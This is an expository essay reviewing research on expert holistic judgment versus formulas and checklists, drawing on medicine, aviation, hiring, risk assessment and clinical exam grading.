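Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. The best-known illustration is a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was then often fatal. They scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived.

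The doctors' overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and some of the correlations went in the wrong direction. But a regression formula could predict survival from the features the same doctors had scored. No computer of the time could have read the biopsies, so the formula depended entirely on the doctors' observations. They had recorded the information that mattered, but their overall ratings didn't reflect it.

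The comparison slightly favored the regression formula because its weights were fitted to the survival times, whereas the doctors were rating severity and may not have had survival in mind. The study shows that the parts contained information that the overall rating lost, but not that a formula with weights chosen in advance would have recovered it.

### How much experts know beyond a weighted sum

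Experts often object that a formula can't capture everything they know. The **lens model**, based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, can be used to measure how much the missing knowledge improves their judgments.

Suppose a dean predicts students' grades from test scores, school rank and letters of recommendation. A researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the actual grades from this information, and another that predicts the dean's predictions from it. The dean's accuracy is then

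r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

- **r_a**, or achievement, is the correlation between the dean's predictions and the actual grades.
- **R_e** is how well the best linear formula predicts the grades.
- **R_s** is how well a linear formula predicts the dean. It is 1 if the dean applies the same weights every time.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the dean's weights are close to the best ones.
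- **C** is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive if the dean tends to be more optimistic than usual about the very students who go on to do better than the formula expected.

The term after the plus sign is what the dean knows beyond a weighted sum. It might come from spotting an unusual combination of strengths, or from something the researcher left out, such as a conversation with the student.

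*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The averages were 0.55 for achievement, 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and only 0.05 for C. Kuncel and colleagues cite this research as evidence that insight beyond the formula is typically zero or very small.

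That is true of the average, but most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with a rule the experimenters had made up. When a laboratory paper didn't report C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was 0. For experts, C averaged 0.17. The last three rows of this table are approximate because they come from putting the averages into the equation.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| G (quality of the weights) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
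| R_e (best linear formula) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| R_s (consistency) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| C (knowledge beyond the sum) | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Part of the accuracy that comes from C | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy with the same weights every time | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Karelaia and Hogarth found no difference in achievement between experts and novices after allowing for the experts' harder tasks. But replacing judges with a model of their own weights would help novices much more than experts. For experts, the gain from removing inconsistency would be nearly cancelled by the loss of valid knowledge that the model leaves out. The experts' weights were a larger problem than their inconsistency, since the best linear formula would reach an achievement of 0.74. Finding that formula takes outcome data, which graders of memos seldom have.

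People also scored higher when they had to find or assess the information themselves. In tasks with more than three pieces of information, they averaged 0.62, compared with 0.46 when the experimenter gave them the values. C was higher too, probably because they noticed things that the researchers hadn't included. A partner reading a memo also assesses the information directly, unlike someone handed a sheet with five scores. This is a reason to be cautious about applying Meehl's result to grading work, because the reader may be picking up some of the quality that the rubric leaves out.

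These averages may need correcting. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews didn't properly allow for measurement error, which could have distorted their estimates and their comparisons between kinds of task.

### Rating talks, colleges and employees

The NIH once declined to replace overall ratings of grant proposals with ratings on separate criteria, on the grounds that nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) therefore compared them at scientific conventions. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria.

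In four of the six sessions, raters agreed more when they used the separate ratings, and the difference was statistically significant in three of these and across all the sessions together. They also agreed more in a second experiment, with posters, but that difference was not significant. These results only partly answer the agency's objection. They show that raters agree more about a talk when they score it by a list, but there was no independent measure of which talks were better.

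In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) tested ratings differently, by comparing them with the raters' own choices. Participants evaluated colleges on four characteristics, either as a whole or one characteristic at a time, and also chose between pairs of colleges. The combined separate ratings matched these choices better than the overall ratings did, so they seem to have reflected people's preferences more faithfully. This held for a set of 10 colleges but not for a set of 60. The combined ratings also followed the four characteristics more closely, but this is less impressive because they were calculated from those characteristics by formula.

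Participants in all three 2010 experiments nevertheless preferred to give overall ratings. The researchers suspected that an overall rating makes it easier to include appealing considerations that shouldn't count. In the third experiment, with job applicants, separate ratings generally did distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant information.

In an experiment described in Strategic Finance, a magazine for management accountants, 120 MBA students played a store manager rating two sales associates. One was the better salesperson, and the other was better suited to becoming an assistant manager. When the students didn't know about an upcoming promotion, it made no difference whether they gave only an overall rating or also rated each performance measure. When they did know, those who gave only an overall rating rated the promotable associate higher. Some did it deliberately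 to justify the promotion, and others seem to have done it without noticing.

The students who rated each measure also gave the overall rating without a formula, so separate scores can restrain a judge even when the judge combines them. In a survey by the same researchers, supervisors and their subordinates generally preferred detailed ratings, unlike the participants in the 2010 experiments. People may like the freedom of an overall rating when they judge others but want more explanation when someone judges them.

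### Interviews and the delayed verdict

Many employers rely most on overall impressions in job interviews. Cremieux's *The Holistic Judgment Conceit* describes experiments by Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid in which 132 people responsible for hiring predicted which of two airline ticket agents would get the better performance rating. Some saw only test scores for mental ability and conscientiousness. Others also saw a rating from an unstructured interview, in which the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind. The interview rating made them more confident but less accurate, because they gave it a lot of weight and it barely predicted performance.

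In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score the answers on a set scale. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put the average correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Only some of this difference can come from how interviewers combine their impressions, because structured interviews also use better questions and give every candidate the same chance to answer them.

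In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was a young officer redesigning interviews for the Israeli army. As he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he told interviewers to ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving on to the next. The interviewers complained that this turned them into robots, so Kahneman let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

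The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, but the closing impression predicted it just as well. Kahneman therefore gave the impression the same weight as the six traits together, and later recommended putting off any overall verdict until after scoring the parts.

This seems to conflict with the job-analysis study, in which people who rated the parts and then formed their own overall judgment did worst. One difference is that the army added the impression to the formula rather than replacing the formula with it. The interviewers had also just spent time with the recruit, so the impression could include things that none of the six traits covered. An overall judgment may be more useful as one item in the formula than as the final decision.

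### Emergency doctors and their decision aids

Some of the strongest evidence for overall judgment comes from emergency medicine. Doctors there can use decision aids, short lists or point scores that help them decide, for instance, whether to X-ray an injured ankle. Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017) reviewed research on these aids and put their conclusion in the title: *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment, and Are Seldom Superior*.

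Part of the conflict with Meehl comes from how people count ties. Meehl claimed that formulas do as well as experts or better, so a tie supports the claim. A tie also favors the formula in college admissions, where a clerk using it can replace hours of committee work. But an emergency doctor has to examine the patient anyway, so an aid that only matches the doctor adds work without improving accuracy. The finding that aids are "seldom superior" to doctors is therefore compatible with Meehl's claim, provided the aids are also seldom worse.

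The information also differs. A decision aid uses perhaps half a dozen findings, while the doctor sees how the patient looks, moves and talks. Meehl showed why this might matter with the example of a formula that correctly predicts that someone goes to the movies every Friday. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Still, extra information can't be the whole explanation, because the counselors in Minnesota had plenty of it and did no better than the clerk.

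The quality of the extra information probably matters more, as does whether the expert has had a chance to learn how to use it. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein argued in 2009 that intuition becomes trustworthy when the situation contains reliable signals and people get enough feedback to learn them. A doctor who suspects a broken ankle can see the X-ray within the hour, while an admissions officer may wait years to learn how a student did.

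Some decision aids include the doctor's overall judgment. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, gives points for findings such as a fast heart rate and coughing up blood. It also gives 3 points, the maximum for any item, if the doctor thinks a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis. If a score like this does as well as a doctor, the result isn't due to the formula alone.

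### Judging the risk of violence

Psychiatrists and psychologists who assess whether a patient or prisoner is likely to become violent have tried a method between formula and free judgment, called **structured professional judgment**. The assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors but doesn't have to add up the ratings. A common instrument, the HCR-20, has 20 items covering the person's history, current mental state and future circumstances. The assessor considers them all and then calls the risk low, moderate or high. Researchers can also add up the item scores to compare the two ways of combining the same ratings.

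Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) did this with 100 forensic psychiatric patients who had been released into the community. The assessors' final ratings predicted violence and improved on what the summed score could predict alone. This is closer to a real counterexample than the emergency studies, because the assessors had scored every item in the sum. But they had also read the patients' files and may have noticed, for example, a specific threat that a general item about hostility doesn't record. The sum was also a plain total, not a formula fitted to past cases of violence.

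Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) combined 118 studies of reoffending by sexual offenders and found that statistically developed formulas were the most accurate, followed by structured professional judgment and then unaided professional judgment. In the few studies that let assessors override a formula's result, the overrides made the predictions worse. Melton's earlier study of 14 college counselors, included in Meehl's book, had suggested the same. Counselors who knew a formula's prediction of a student's grades tended to make less accurate predictions than the formula did.

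Formulas sometimes miss exceptional facts that should change a prediction ("broken legs"), but people seem to see such exceptions too often. Kuncel and colleagues suggest letting experts start from the formula's score and make only limited adjustments, with a written reason for each. An organization that keeps these reasons can later check whether the adjustments helped.

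## Checklists against forgotten steps in surgery, intensive care, aviation and diagnosis

A formula can help people who have the right information but combine it badly. Surgeons and pilots sometimes simply forget a step they know well. A written list might keep a surgeon from forgetting to order an antibiotic before the first cut, but better weighing of the evidence wouldn't.

Small lapses add up. Suppose an operation has 19 safety steps and the team remembers each of them 98% of the time (the numbers are invented). If the lapses are independent, the team completes every step in

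0.98¹⁹ = 0.68

of its operations, so about one patient in three misses something. Now suppose the team also reads through a list and catches 95% of the forgotten steps. The chance of missing any particular step falls to 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, and the team completes all 19 in 98% of operations, although nobody on it has become a better surgeon.

This assumes that the team knows the right steps and that people actually recheck each item when they reach it. Airline pilots don't always do so, and in diagnosis the right steps are often unclear.

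### What makes a good checklist item

Pilots were using checklists long before surgeons, but in *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener report finding no research on how to design one. Investigators had partly blamed misuse of a checklist for three US airliner crashes within 25 months. In two of them, the crew had tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights, interviewed 15 pilots and read accident and incident reports. They didn't run experiments to compare lists, so their advice is based on observation and on what psychologists know about memory and attention.

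Most airlines use "challenge and response" checklists. The pilots first set up the plane from memory. One of them then reads out each item, and another checks it and answers. A forgotten step causes trouble only if the crew misses it twice. With a "do-list", the crew reads each item and then carries it out, so there is no second check, and an item skipped after an interruption can easily go unnoticed.

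But people may not really make the second check. Before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth, the second officer called out "flaps" and the first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light". That was the right answer for takeoff, but the flaps weren't extended. He replied less than a second after the call, which left hardly any time to look. Degani and Wiener also saw pilots touch the checklist card without taking it out of its slot, then recite the items from memory. A list recited this way catches far fewer than 95% of lapses.

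Degani and Wiener therefore recommend that pilots answer each item with the actual setting, such as "Altimeters, 30.10", since anyone can say "checked" without looking. This works only for items the pilot can see. But the Delta officer did give a number, so requiring the setting isn't enough. Degani and Wiener also suggest that pilots touch or point to each control as they check it.

A longer checklist covers more, but pilots may rush through it or not use it at all. Some older planes had as many as 76 items on the list for the period before engine start, and pilots complained of accidentally skipping lines. Airlines disagreed about some items. For example, some considered the shoulder harness critical, while others thought that pilots fasten it automatically and that forgetting it was unlikely to lead to an accident. Pilots call the most serious items "killer items", because missing just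 one can cause a crash. Degani and Wiener advise splitting long lists into shorter ones and putting the most critical items near the top, because an interruption becomes more likely as time passes.

A checklist also works best during a pause in the work. Some airlines had crews complete the takeoff checklist on the runway or just before entering it, when they also had to listen to air traffic control and watch for other planes. Degani and Wiener recommend checking the critical items earlier. Items can also come up too soon. One crew in Denver reached the end of the preflight list before the plane was refueled, put off the fuel item, and noticed about ten minutes after takeoff that nobody had filled the tanks. According to the crew's report, the fuel was late for about three quarters of the airline's departures from Denver.

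These recommendations can conflict. For example, when the most critical item is not the next one along the instrument panel, Degani and Wiener would usually still put it first.

### Catheter infections in Michigan

Intensive care units often give patients a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in US units, and up to 28,000 deaths.

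Doctors already knew how to prevent many of these infections, but it was hard to get busy staff to take every step every time. The researchers chose five procedures that US health authorities recommended: washing hands, using full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters patients no longer need.

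The project covered 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Within three months, the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero. The mean, which a few units with high rates can pull up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that the infection rate had fallen by 66%.

The project had no control group because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Nearly half the units supplied no figures from before the project, although the fall was at least as large among the 53 that reported throughout. Later research supports the result. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnographic study of a patient safety program, describes a randomized trial elsewhere in which hospitals that adopted the Michigan program improved faster than the general trend. In another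 analysis, deaths in hospital fell in 95 of the Michigan hospitals relative to 364 others in the region, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly.

It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from the checklist. The units also trained their staff, kept the supplies together on a cart, discussed every day whether each catheter could come out, and received regular reports of their infection rates. Staff stopped colleagues who weren't following the procedures, except in emergencies. Pronovost and colleagues didn't test these measures separately.

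The other parts may have mattered because a checklist item such as "clean the skin with chlorhexidine" achieves little in a unit that has no chlorhexidine. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their intensive care units' catheter insertion kits. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives, and six weeks later 43 hospitals had it on their carts.

### The surgical checklist in eight cities and in Ontario

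The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team goes through it at three pauses: before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Its items include confirming the patient's identity and operation, and checking that the patient has received any antibiotics on time.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a surgical safety checklist. Deaths fell by almost half and major complications by more than a third. Omitted steps were clearly part of the problem, because all eight hospitals already had antibiotics and pulse oximeters (devices that measure oxygen in the blood) but had not used them consistently,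 according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

Thousands of hospitals then took up the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used one. This let Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, repeat the comparison in 101 hospitals, using a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist and another afterwards. Most hospitals used a Canadian version of the list.

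| | Eight cities | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. If it caused the whole fall in deaths, it saved about 64 lives in three months (0.06% of 106,370). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit but not with a reduction of nearly half, like the one in the eight cities.

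Among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly higher than in the eight cities, and it fell only to 1.58%. So although most of Ontario's patients went home the same day and a fifth were having eye surgery, their good health seems unlikely to explain why the checklist helped so little. The hospitals may have had less to gain. If they already gave antibiotics reliably, for example, a reminder would have prevented fewer mistakes than in a hospital that often forgot.

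### Why the surgical results disagree

Some researchers think that Ontario's hospitals didn't really use the list, although by their own figures the hospitals used it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial accompanying the study, and The Hospitalist's title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarizes the objection. The ministry also didn't require formal team training, whereas most of the other studies with large improvements combined a checklist with extensive training or used a much broader set of lists.

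Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use could explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where surgical teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams had completed it, and no lower for the rest. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of completing the list, because teams may skip it when a patient is bleeding heavily, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

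The other explanation is that the early results were inflated. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching them (the Hawthorne effect). Hospitals whose results improved are also more likely to publish them. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. If only the six had published, the checklist would have looked like a success. The Ontario study had no control group either, but the researchers point out that surgical results tend to improve over time, which would have made the checklist look better than it was.

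Urbach and colleagues looked for one sign of poor use by checking whether hospitals that adopted the checklist early, which they supposed were more enthusiastic about it, improved more than the others. The early adopters did not improve more. This is weak evidence, because an early date is a rough guide to enthusiasm and more than a third of the hospitals started in the same month.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The Ontario figures show what happened when a government pressed every hospital to use a list, and a well-trained team might achieve much more with one. But it's hard to believe that a list alone usually halves deaths. Newer reviews haven't settled the question. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) examined three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist, all of which associated it with fewer deaths and complications. However, most of the underlying studies were observational,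 and overall confidence in the reviews' results was rated "critically low" using a standard assessment tool.

### Emergencies in a simulated operating room

An experiment can test a checklist's effect on memory more directly if the same team works both with and without one. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals dealt with simulated emergencies such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Any one doctor may see such crises too rarely to learn the steps by repetition. Each team had checklists in a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and relied on memory in the others.

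Across 106 operating-room crisis scenarios, surgical teams missed 23% of the recommended steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had checklists, according to *Surgical checklists improve safety in OR crises*, a report in the trade magazine Becker's ASC. Each team worked both ways, so differences between hospitals or kinds of patient can't explain the gap. This is the clearest evidence here that written steps can prevent omissions, even among experienced people under pressure.

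The trial measured how many recommended steps a team carried out, which is what the lists were meant to increase. It therefore shows that teams carry out more of the steps when they have a list, but the effect on patients depends on how much good those steps do. Taking part in a trial also prompts teams to use the list. Degani and Wiener found that pilots had to remember to start the checklist themselves. They relied on personal cues, such as the closing of the passenger doors, and could miss them when busy. A surgical team in a real emergency might also not think to use the list.

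### Diagnosis

These successes led doctors to ask whether lists could also prevent wrong diagnoses. In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed some checklists that give general advice about how to think, some that list diseases that could explain a symptom, and some that list common mistakes with a particular disease.

When a checklist says "give the antibiotic", the doctor can simply give it. When it says "consider a blood clot in the lungs", the doctor still has to judge how likely a clot is, given a fast pulse, a normal X-ray and a patient who has just run up the stairs. General advice helps even less with that judgment. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of research on diagnostic errors, describes a checklist called TWED, which prompts doctors to question their first diagnosis, ask what else it could be and look for enough evidence. A doctor can do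 all of this and still be wrong if they have never heard of the right disease.

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 participants, on checklists and other aids to reasoning. After leaving out three experiments that first trained people with the tool, the researchers found an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average person using a tool would score higher than about 58% of people without one. The researchers considered this improvement small but clinically important. They found no significant differences between subgroups, so hospitals can't use the review to decide which tool to choose or who would benefit most.

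Electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, are a good test of checklists because a doctor reading one can forget to measure an interval, or can measure everything and still misunderstand the pattern. The physician Matthew Sibbald and others developed a checklist that directs the reader to features such as the heart's rate and rhythm. In a 2013 experiment, cardiology fellows averaged 0.39 errors with the list and 1.04 without it, according to *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of studies from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer then tested 44 clinicians, ranging from novices to experts, in *Finding and fixing mistakes*. The list reduced errors slightly at every level, and novices benefited most.

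A checklist for examining the heart, also in the agency's table, raised the accuracy of internal medicine residents from 46% to 51%, but only when they could get more information while using it. This would make sense if checklists help mainly by getting people to go back and look at something they missed. In a study with primary care doctors and real patients, a list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference.

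Researchers later compared a content list with general reminders to think again. They gave 61 doctors in training the same 20 ECGs. Each doctor wrote down an interpretation and then reviewed it with a list of ECG features, a list of cognitive biases to watch for, or only a general instruction to check for errors. Ten cases included misleading information, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis in the patient's history.

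Neither list significantly reduced errors. The bias list didn't help even in the cases with traps, although the traps caused more mistakes. The doctors changed only 97 of their 1,220 interpretations, and those 97 contained an average of 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after it. Experience mattered far more. Senior trainees averaged 0.60 errors per ECG, compared with 1.52 for juniors.

The content list may have done better in 2013 because the ECGs were harder, so readers had more to miss. The later experiment was also fairly small and could have failed to detect a modest benefit. The evidence for general reminders is more consistently disappointing. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a prompt called SLOW, meant to make doctors pause and reconsider. *Diagnostic Reboot*, a later proposal for improving diagnosis, reports that SLOW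 made no difference to their accuracy. People seldom know which of their diagnoses are wrong, so they don't know where to look when told to check for mistakes.

Going through a list before forming any hypothesis could make a diagnosis worse. When the medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman and others tested this with ECGs in 1999, errors increased. One possible reason is that a hypothesis helps the reader judge which of many small irregularities matter. Someone who records every feature without one may give too much weight to a harmless irregularity.

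### Using completed lists to measure quality

Nearly all these researchers measured how well people worked with a list, not how accurately their work can be graded with one. But Ontario also used checklists as a kind of grade, by publishing how often each hospital completed them. By 2013, almost every large community hospital reported 99% or 100%. Even if accurate, figures this similar could hardly distinguish a good hospital from a bad one.

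Completion rates can also be misleading where they vary. In the Dutch hospital, grading surgical teams by their completed lists might have given the lowest marks to the teams with the sickest patients. The simulated emergencies avoid this problem because the researchers controlled what each team faced. Counting missed steps there is a reasonable way to measure how well teams avoid omissions, which is an important part of handling a crisis.

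Anyone who scores a checklist also has to decide how to combine the items. Failing to extend the flaps and forgetting a shoulder harness each count as one missed item, but only the flap error is likely to bring the plane down. For killer items, whose omission could be fatal, requiring every one makes more sense than adding up a total. The other items could still contribute to a score, as long as a high score can't make up for a missing killer item.

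The choice of items is a bigger obstacle to using a working list for grading, because only a grading list has to be nearly complete. A surgical team could complete all 19 items on the WHO list even if the surgeon stitched badly, because none of the items is about stitching.

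## Expert impressions against checklists in clinical exams, medical images and road design

Examiners in medical schools can tick off what a student did or judge how well the student did it. Many schools ask for both, so researchers can compare the two scores for the same performance. These comparisons usually use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a format that dates from the early 1970s. Students move between timed stations and carry out a task at each one, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient.

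In this field, a "global rating scale" often has several items rather than a single overall mark. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) found that the scales had six items on average and the checklists nineteen. On a typical global item, an examiner rates the candidate's handling of the instruments on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of these studies therefore compare a few broad, graded criteria with a long list of narrow yes-or-no ones, which makes them better evidence about how finely to split a judgment than about whether to split it at all.

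### Do checklists penalize experts?

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training on eight simulated procedures. Two surgeons marked each procedure. One filled in a checklist and then a global rating scale, and the other used only the global scale. Scores were more consistent across procedures on the global ratings (reliability 0.85 when the surgeon used only that scale) than on the checklists (0.79). Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. The global ratings also predicted independent evaluators' judgments of the finished operations better than the checklists did. Filling in the checklist first didn't make the global ratings more valid.

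In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), medical students, family practice residents and experienced family doctors interviewed actors playing two psychiatric patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings but scored worse than the residents and students on the checklists.

The usual explanation is that experts leave out steps they don't need. Suppose a checklist for a patient with chest pain has 20 questions. A student who doesn't yet know which questions matter asks 16. An experienced doctor recognizes the pattern after six, asks two more to rule out something dangerous, and makes the right diagnosis. The student scores 80% and the doctor 40%. Dawes's condition that more of each quality is always better fails here, because the doctor would waste time asking some of the questions that help the student.

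The same pattern appeared when 23 people, from medical students to senior specialists, put a breathing tube into a newborn-sized mannequin. Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, compared the participants' scores with the number of real babies they had intubated.

| Successful intubations before the test | Average checklist score (out of 18) |
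|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| 1–29 | 10.0 |
| 30–100 | 13.8 |
| More than 100 | 10.5 |

The most experienced people still did well on the global ratings, but those ratings weren't necessarily more accurate than the checklist. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the experts skipped some of the preparation because they were confident, or because they now had few chances to do the procedure. They also warn that someone who skips preparation may be unprepared when an intubation turns out to be difficult. The checklist scores reflected more than attention to minor steps, since they had a correlation of 0.95 with a standard grade for how well the person had exposed the opening of the windpipe. An examiner who admires a fluent performance may overlook the steps that the expert skipped.

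A small German experiment gives weaker support to the claim that checklists miss expertise. In *Development of a novel global rating scale for objective structured assessment* (2021), Zoller, Hölle and colleagues had twelve teams treat a simulated heart patient. Each team consisted of two medical students and a leader, who was a student, a paramedic or an emergency doctor. The median global score was 22.75 for student-led teams, 31.25 for paramedic-led teams and 39.00 for doctor-led teams. The checklist score was 12 for student-led teams and almost the same for teams led by paramedics (16.75) and doctors (16.50). With only four teams of each kind, the difference between paramedics and doctors wasn't statistically significant on either measure. Some raters also knew the participants and how experienced they were, which could have raised the doctors' global scores.

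Wood and Pugh (2019) thought the field had drawn a general rule from the two psychiatric interviews. They looked at 27 stations where internal medicine residents in their first four years of training had received both ratings and checklist scores. Both scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and the ratings alone rose at only one.

The two findings may be compatible. Wood and Pugh tested only residents, whereas Hodges and colleagues included doctors who had finished training. Checklist scores could rise while doctors are learning the steps and fall once they know which ones they can skip. If so, a checklist could be a fair test for trainees but a poor one for choosing among experienced doctors.

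### What the larger review found

Ilgen and colleagues combined 45 studies in which 1,819 trainees received both checklist scores and overall ratings in simulations. The checklists did better than their reputation suggested.

| Average reliability | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Between items | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The two methods usually separated levels of training about equally well, but when they differed, the global rating normally did better. Its advantage in the last two rows of the table is harder to interpret. A halo effect would also make the items on a global scale agree with one another, so 0.92 could be a sign of a problem. Nearly all the studies with several stations also used the same global scale throughout but a new checklist for each task, which could make the global scores look more consistent.

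In 39 of the 45 studies, the same person filled in both forms. The average correlation of 0.76 between the two scores may therefore partly reflect one rater's impression influencing both. Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and Reliability of Global Rating versus Checklist Scores*, found a higher correlation, 0.92, in a final exam for 36 medical students in Rwanda. Each examiner completed the checklist and then gave a verdict of pass, borderline or fail.

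In their global ratings, the Rwandan examiners failed students six times at individual stations, although no student's checklist score was below the pass mark. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that global ratings discriminate better. But at two other stations the examiners passed all 36 students, even though the students' checklist scores varied. Without an independent measure of the students' skill, we can't tell which differences were real.

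### Fixed procedures and emergencies

The results vary widely by task. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, Canton, Foley and colleagues (2022) had two surgeons watch videos of trainees washing their hands and putting on gowns and gloves. The surgeons' total scores on a 22-item checklist agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99. The median score was 9 for beginners, 20 for students with some surgical experience, and 21.5 for residents and fellows. The study didn't compare the checklist with a global rating, but a global rating could hardly have done much better.

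Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, found the opposite in a Dutch emergency care course that residents had to pass before working in an emergency department. Eight raters watched videos of 22 residents treating a simulated patient. Reliability was 0.30 for whether the residents had made the critical decisions on the checklist correctly, 0.39 for whether they had made them in time, and 0.50 for a single global mark out of ten. The global mark was also more closely related to the residents' written test scores.

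Even 0.50 is low for an exam that can stop someone from starting a job. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the average of *n* raters has a reliability of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This assumes that the raters make independent errors. Four raters with a reliability of 0.50 each would together reach 2/2.5, or 0.80. The real exam used one rater, but Dankbaar and colleagues also calculated that the global mark would need four to reach this level. The checklist would need five for timeliness and thirteen for correctness.

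The raters, who included surgeons, anesthetists and emergency doctors, said afterwards that they had disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. When giving an overall mark, each rater can give less weight to an item that seems unimportant, but on a checklist, raters who disagree about an item may tick it differently. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that broader ratings should generally replace checklists in exams.

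Their evidence doesn't seem strong enough for such a general conclusion. The videos came from two cases in which residents had averaged 92% and 96% on the checklist during the live exam. This kind of reliability compares differences between candidates with disagreement between raters, so it tends to be low when nearly everyone does the same things. The scrubbing study had an advantage because it compared complete beginners with trained surgeons, who are easy to tell apart.

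Whether a task follows a fixed procedure doesn't fully determine whether a checklist or an overall rating suits it better. Scrubbing has a set order, which seems to favor a checklist, while the right actions in an emergency depend on the patient, which seems to favor an overall rating. But *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, a study of simulated emergencies with children, found agreement between raters above 0.9 for both methods, and attributed it to careful design and rater training. Intubation follows a fairly fixed procedure, yet the most experienced people still lost points.

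A better question may be whether a step is necessary no matter who does it. A surgeon who touches the tap with a clean hand has to start again, however many operations they have done, so the list works for beginners and experts alike. Canton and colleagues say that failing any one item should mean failing the whole procedure, so their 22-point total is useful for measuring progress but not for deciding who may enter the operating room.

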